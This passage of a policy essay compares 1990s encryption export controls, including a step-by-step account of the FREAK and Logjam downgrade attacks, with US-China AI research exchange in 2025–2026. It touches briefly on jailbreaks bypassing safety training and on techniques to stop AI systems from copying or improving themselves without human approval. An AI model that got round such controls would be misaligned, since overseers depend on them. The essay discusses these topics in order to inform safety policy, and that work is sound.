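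In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department. The administration let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give the authorities a way to obtain a user's key. In January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits on commercial products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records that the government kept the right to review products before sale and to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

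### What foreign companies were selling

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in a December 1997 survey. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. Hoffman's team judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. They also cited the German company Brokat, which had won half of the European internet banking market by offering banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided.

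Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that wanted looser controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey mostly counted products found on websites and did not measure how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and NSA found that American software still dominated the world market, but that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software.

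Both findings can be true, because a foreign bank or army that wanted strong encryption could buy it elsewhere, while most people abroad used whatever came with their American browser. In that case, the limits would have weakened ordinary users' security more than they slowed a determined rival.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise during a later argument over whether governments should have special access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The total is not comparable with the 1999 figure because the researchers compiled their lists differently. But it supports the same conclusion, that buyers have many alternatives when a limit binds only American companies.

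### FREAK and Logjam

American companies no longer had to sell weak encryption after 2000, but their engineers left the weak settings in place. Web servers and browsers begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher. In the 1990s programmers included "export-grade" options so that an American server could still connect to a weaker browser abroad. In 2015 many servers still used those options if a browser requested them.

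In March 2015 researchers at Microsoft and INRIA, a French computer science institute, and their colleagues announced the FREAK attack, which works in these steps:

1. The browser asks the server for a strong connection, and an attacker between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server sends a temporary 512-bit key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
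4. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret for the session and reads or alters what passes between them.

By then an attacker could factor a 512-bit key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same temporary key for hours or days, so the attacker could factor it once and reuse the result. When the researchers announced the flaw, it affected about 37 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and about 10 per cent of the million most popular sites. They demonstrated the attack on sites including the NSA's own public website.

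Two months later a team with some of the same members announced Logjam, an attack on the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published. An attacker again altered the browser's request, this time to obtain a 512-bit prime. The flaw was in the connection protocol itself. The server's signature did not cover the choice of cipher, so the browser could not detect the change. About four-fifths of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable.

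Browser makers and site owners could fix both problems with software updates, and nobody has shown that criminals used either attack widely. The export rules were only part of the cause, since programmers had also left obsolete options in place and FREAK needed a further mistake in the browser. But without the rules there would have been no reason to build the weak options. The limits were never meant to weaken Americans' security, but Americans were also at risk because their browsers connected to the same servers.

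### The intelligence the limits may have preserved

The NSA feared that foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, would buy better ciphers once academics drew attention to cryptography. Its officials also feared that open research would shorten the life of American equipment, some of which stayed in use for decades. They argued that even delay was valuable, because the United States could read a foreign ministry's messages for as long as the ministry kept a weak cipher.

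Inman's later account gives that argument mixed support. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that less foreign traffic became encrypted than he had expected, so the damage from public cryptography was smaller than he had feared. But he attributed this to a lack of demand outside governments, even when strong systems were available, rather than to the export limits. Hellman added that people who used strong ciphers often made mistakes that still let an agency read their messages.

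The best public evidence that weak foreign ciphers were valuable comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company from 1970. It sold rigged machines to governments around the world, and the two agencies read those governments' messages for decades. The case shows how much intelligence weak encryption could yield, but American export rules did not bind the Swiss company that supplied it.

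The government has not published a list of the messages it could read because of the 40-bit limit, or of those it could no longer read after 2000. Johnson's history is heavily censored in several passages on NSA's work on DES and its dealings with researchers. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the intelligence gained with the security lost.

A National Research Council committee tried to make that comparison. Most of its members had security clearances and received classified briefings. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without ending them. The committee thought that widespread use of cryptography was inevitable and would do more good than harm. It also concluded that people without clearances could debate the policy sensibly, because the classified details were not essential to the main arguments.

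Inman changed his mind. Asked in 2014 whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly strong encryption could protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the harm that weak security outside government could do.

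## How far the record applies to AI research exchange

Scientists in the United States and China still read each other's AI papers and write some papers together, so the United States has not cut off AI research exchange with China the way it cut off Britain in 1946. The two governments restrict particular people, projects and products, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

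### Limits on chips, people, projects and models

The firmest American limits are on hardware. Since October 2022 the US government has controlled exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls as an explicit effort to protect an American advantage in AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the US government tightened the controls just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two sides left the dispute over chips unresolved. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could strain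 relations. Chip controls restrict goods rather than research, people or documents, so they do not in themselves cut off scientific collaboration.

Limits on people have been less consistent. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military use of civilian technology, and President Biden kept the order. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential work.

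Funding rules now deny Pentagon money to some joint university projects with listed Chinese institutions. Under American export law, an engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States has exported it to that colleague's country, though published research is exempt. Bucknall and colleagues say universities ask researchers to check a partner's name against sanctions lists and consider any military links. They point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology, so most don't tell a researcher whether the subject itself is a concern.

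Companies decide who may use their models. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, wherever they operate. Chinese developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their best models. Americans can therefore download and study those models without permission, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American ones.

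### What Washington and Beijing still discuss

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal left out chip export controls, so the two governments could talk about accidents without first settling their main dispute. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

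Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days after Bessent's proposal. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced the incident channel and reported that the next round of talks on AI's risks and benefits would take place in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthrough in the visit, though some experts it cited valued the new working groups, which could keep a problem from escalating.

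Two months later, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but it was unclear whether a warning would reach anyone with the authority to act.

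At Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on television the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and is much harder to check, because a foreign observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

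Unofficial contacts continue alongside these talks. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists have issued joint statements and, in Venice, named verification as a subject for joint research. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked on an international scientific report on AI safety, whose first version appeared in May 2024. Government safety institutes provide less contact between China and the West. The United States and Britain test models together, but China was not a founding member of the institutes' network.

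### The Manchester Compact

Britain proposed a wider agreement on 30 November 2026. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior members of Parliament that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
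- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of the members who questioned him, includes the letter's main warning. AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and said that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. Byrne answered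 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company.

The plan needs support from the United States and China, the two countries least likely to want the same rules. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but has to bring in both. Trump declared his opposition to global rules 11 days before Burnham spoke.

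The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for any such plan. In 1946, the year of the McMahon Act, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control the raw materials for atomic bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will not think it fair to lock in another country's lead. Burnham's guardrails are easier to accept because they do not say who may build the most capable systems, but Chinese officials could still ask who would choose the independent experts and who counts as a bad actor.

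### Rivals with a long history of joint work

The case for restricting exchange with China is stronger than the case for restriction was in 1946, because the McMahon Act shut out allies and China is a rival. The United States lost little when Britain built a bomb, since Britain was never going to use it against Americans, and the two countries later shared weapon designs. Americans cannot expect the same of China if their research improves a Chinese military system.

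The two cases are more alike in what the excluded country already knows. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it was still ahead in the latest complete figures. Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years was for a country working in isolation, but China has had decades of contact.

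American companies helped build that knowledge. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there published a neural network design called deep residual nets. Engineers had found that adding layers to a network eventually made it harder to train. The Beijing team added a shortcut around each group of layers, so that the group had to learn only a correction to the signal passing through. This made much deeper networks practical, and developers around the world adopted the idea. Because researchers in China made the advance while working for an American company, neither country could have claimed it as its own secret.

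A government that ended AI research exchange now would be in much the same position as the United States in 1946 or the Soviet Union in 1960, because its partner would already have learned much of what it needed. The politics around the laboratory exchange that stopped in 1999 were more like today's, but that exchange was tiny and covered only a few approved subjects. Ending joint AI research would interrupt far more work, though perhaps less safety work than talk of cooperation suggests, since most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

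### Private laboratories and published papers

In 1946 the American government owned the plants and employed or paid nearly everyone who knew how they worked, so it could stop the exchange by law. Hatz reports that critics doubt the nuclear comparison applies to AI because private companies do much of the research, the technology has uses across the whole economy, its development is fast and uncertain, and outsiders find it hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

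Cryptography is the closest precedent, because private researchers published their work in that field too. Export limits on cryptography harmed Americans' own software, and a rule that stopped a company from sharing an AI safety method abroad could do similar harm. Foreign developers would go on releasing models without it, and people who downloaded them, including Americans, would have less protection.

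Published papers already carry a good deal of safety knowledge between the two countries. A ban on visits or joint projects would not stop that, so a cut-off would do less harm than the McMahon Act did and would also be less effective. Papers usually leave out the practical skill of training a large model, which is what Groves would have wanted to protect. They also leave out accidents that a company would rather not discuss. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss whatever journalists did not hear about. The Soviet government hid the Kyshtym explosion for more than 30 years. An incident channel would add most by covering hidden accidents, because neither side can learn about them from the other's research.

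AI differs most from the nuclear record in verification, and this makes losing contact more harmful. Training a model does not release dust that other countries can detect, as a bomb test does. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show which model is being trained there or whether anyone is testing it for safety. Governments would find it hard to write an AI treaty like the 1963 test ban, which each country could check from its own territory, so they would depend more on methods that both sides had agreed on and trusted.

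### A rival only months behind

In 1945 Groves could imagine keeping a nuclear lead for a decade. The best Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading American models by some months. Cutting off joint research could at most lengthen that gap, since Chinese developers do not need American partners to build a capable model.

Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who used the Manhattan Project to test the idea that a leading country could postpone its safety work until it was close to building powerful AI. Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak about as fast as they did in wartime and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety work. This is a reason not to rely on a lead, though it does not show that a few extra months would be worthless.

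Chinese companies have also begun making safety promises without any formal exchange with the United States. In 2024, a think tank under China's industry ministry published voluntary commitments, and 17 companies signed the first version, including several leading AI developers. Signing a promise is weak evidence of what a company does with its models. But an excluded country may do safety work for its own reasons, as China did with its warhead explosives. It is more likely to lack a particular measurement, as Britain did with graphite, than to lack interest in avoiding accidents.

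### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of AI safety research two rivals could work on together without too much risk. They name four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the country that shares. It might expose sensitive information, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study to see whether an AI could attack it. It might also give a partner an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in software both sides use.

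They then judge four areas of research against those risks.

| Area | What the partners would do | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to confirm a claim about a model or data centre | Inspectors may see security systems; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Better suited to rivals |
| Protocols | Write shared safety procedures and definitions | Governments may shape the rules to favour their own companies | Better suited to rivals |
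| Infrastructure | Share software or computing power for safety research | A partner may misuse the computers or plant a backdoor | Harder |
| Evaluations | Test what models can do and how safely they behave | Methods that bring out dangerous abilities may help a rival develop them | Harder |

Verification works well because it can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier who already has the data needs only to confirm or refute the claim, while an evaluator who does not know the data has to investigate the model and may learn a great deal about it. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, worked on a similar principle, since each country knew in advance how much detail the other's cameras could record.

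The method is less safe when it depends on hardware. Engineers may need to know how a chip works to design a device that reports its use, and an inspector in a data centre may notice how its owners protect it. A dishonest partner might design a check that it could pass while secretly breaking the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people who find flaws in it. Open publication helped cryptographers similarly, because outsiders could find weak ciphers that secret review might have missed. But few of these methods are ready. Research on measuring computing use has barely begun, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for large language models.

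Protocols are safer to discuss because they mostly record what both sides already know. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to protect a model's weights from theft, without revealing their own defences. They already cooperate on cryptographic standards while keeping their own equipment secret. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to help their own industries, although Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential bodies still work well.

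Sharing evaluations is riskier than it sounds, because a method for testing a model fully can also make it more capable. Telling language models to "think step by step", for example, once improved their results on many tasks. A developer might also use a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack to measure its progress towards building one that could. Strauss's worry about sharing radiation dose tables would be more justified here. American and British institutes have tested models jointly, but they had the trust of allies. Rivals could start with less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model gives false answers.

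RAND, an American policy research institute, gave similar advice in 2025, favoring cooperation on risk management protocols and incident reporting. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND, so this agreement is not fully independent. The advice also fits the record of the dose conferences, which continued after the Fuchs affair.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of these areas and left their specific benefits for others to study. Low-risk exchanges can also have little value, because partners who share only what both already know teach each other little. Zinn's advice on graphite was useful to the British because they lacked that knowledge, and a committee that approved only low-risk subjects would probably have stopped him from giving it.

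### The search for an AI equivalent of a PAL

People who favour a safety exception for AI often look for a counterpart to the PAL, meaning a safeguard that does not make a system more powerful. Hatz notes that Ding considered "Permissive Action Links for AI" when drawing lessons from his nuclear cases. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique for reliably keeping an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval might qualify, and that a country could share it if it revealed no secrets.

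The closest match to the PAL would be hardware that keeps a model's weights encrypted and lets only authorised people run the model. An engineer could explain the principle, as American officials did with PALs, without handing over a model, and the recipient could build its own version. Like a PAL, the hardware would be a security measure, so it would not stop a model from behaving dangerously for authorised users.

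Methods of making the model itself behave well are harder to separate from its capabilities. Developers commonly train a model with human feedback, in which people compare its answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. This reduces harmful answers but also makes the model more useful, so a government that shared the method would also improve a rival's product. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities". They also warn that trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The better comparison for these methods is one-point safety, which engineers had to design into the warhead and test.

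Nobody has yet built an AI equivalent of the nuclear weapons lock, so no government is withholding one. In 1962 American engineers knew that their device worked, and officials only had to decide whom to tell. AI researchers are still looking for methods that work reliably, and the British institute's letter expresses doubt that they will keep up. Rivals could gain from sharing failed attempts as well as successes, since a method that fails on one company's model may fail on another's. If Ding is right that engineers need working relationships to share complex methods, ending contact now could also make it impossible to share one quickly once someone finds it.

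### How long a delay would have to be

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the benefits and drawbacks of a cut-off compare. They are not an estimate of the danger from any country's AI.

Suppose that a rival has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI accident each year if research exchange continues. Its chance of at least one accident over ten years is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. Suppose also that without exchange the rival misses some safety lessons, and its annual risk doubles to 2 per cent. If the cut-off does not slow the rival at all, its ten-year risk rises to about 18.3 per cent.

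A cut-off that delays the rival leaves fewer years in which an accident can happen. Five years at 2 per cent carry a total risk of about 9.6 per cent, the same as ten years at 1 per cent. The cut-off must therefore delay the rival by about five of the ten years to break even. In general, if *p* is the yearly risk with exchange, *q* the yearly risk without it, and *T* the number of years, the break-even delay *D* is:

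*D* = *T* × [1 − ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)]

The answer depends heavily on how much safer exchange makes the rival. In the table, the risk with exchange is 1 per cent a year throughout.

| Yearly risk without exchange | Delay needed to break even over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 11 months |
| 1.2% | 1 year 8 months |
| 1.5% | 3 years 4 months |
| 2% | 5 years |
| 4% | 7 years 6 months |

The end of Soviet help may have delayed China's first atomic bomb by two to four years. A delay of that length would be worthwhile in this example only if the yearly risk without exchange stayed below roughly 1.25 to 1.7 per cent. But the Soviet Union had been supplying whole factories. Ending talks about AI safety would take away much less, and might delay a rival by months or not at all. For a six-month delay, the limit would be about 1.05 per cent, so even a small loss of safety knowledge would outweigh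 the benefit of the delay. A supporter of restriction could answer that safety talks make little difference to the rival's risk, and the nuclear record contains few cases that would prove this wrong.

The sum also counts only accidents, though the strongest reason to slow a rival may be what it would do with a powerful system on purpose. It treats every accident as equally bad and leaves out the risk during the delay, when the rival would still be using weaker models, perhaps carelessly. A later start might also give researchers time to find better methods, so the risk in the remaining years could be below 2 per cent.

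The choice of ten years also matters, because a delayed rival still builds its system and runs the risk afterwards. Over 20 years, a cut-off that doubled the yearly risk would need to delay the rival by about ten years to offset the added risk. Supporters would have to argue that the danger is concentrated in the next few years, or that the leading country could use the delay to make everyone safer later.

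The example also assumes that the leading country's own risk stays constant. In a model of technology races that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A cut-off might reduce the danger by widening the gap, or increase it if each side assumed the worst about work it could no longer see. It could also deprive the leading country of a warning. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a dangerous fault in a training method that American companies also used, and those companies never heard about it, the resulting accident could happen in the United States.
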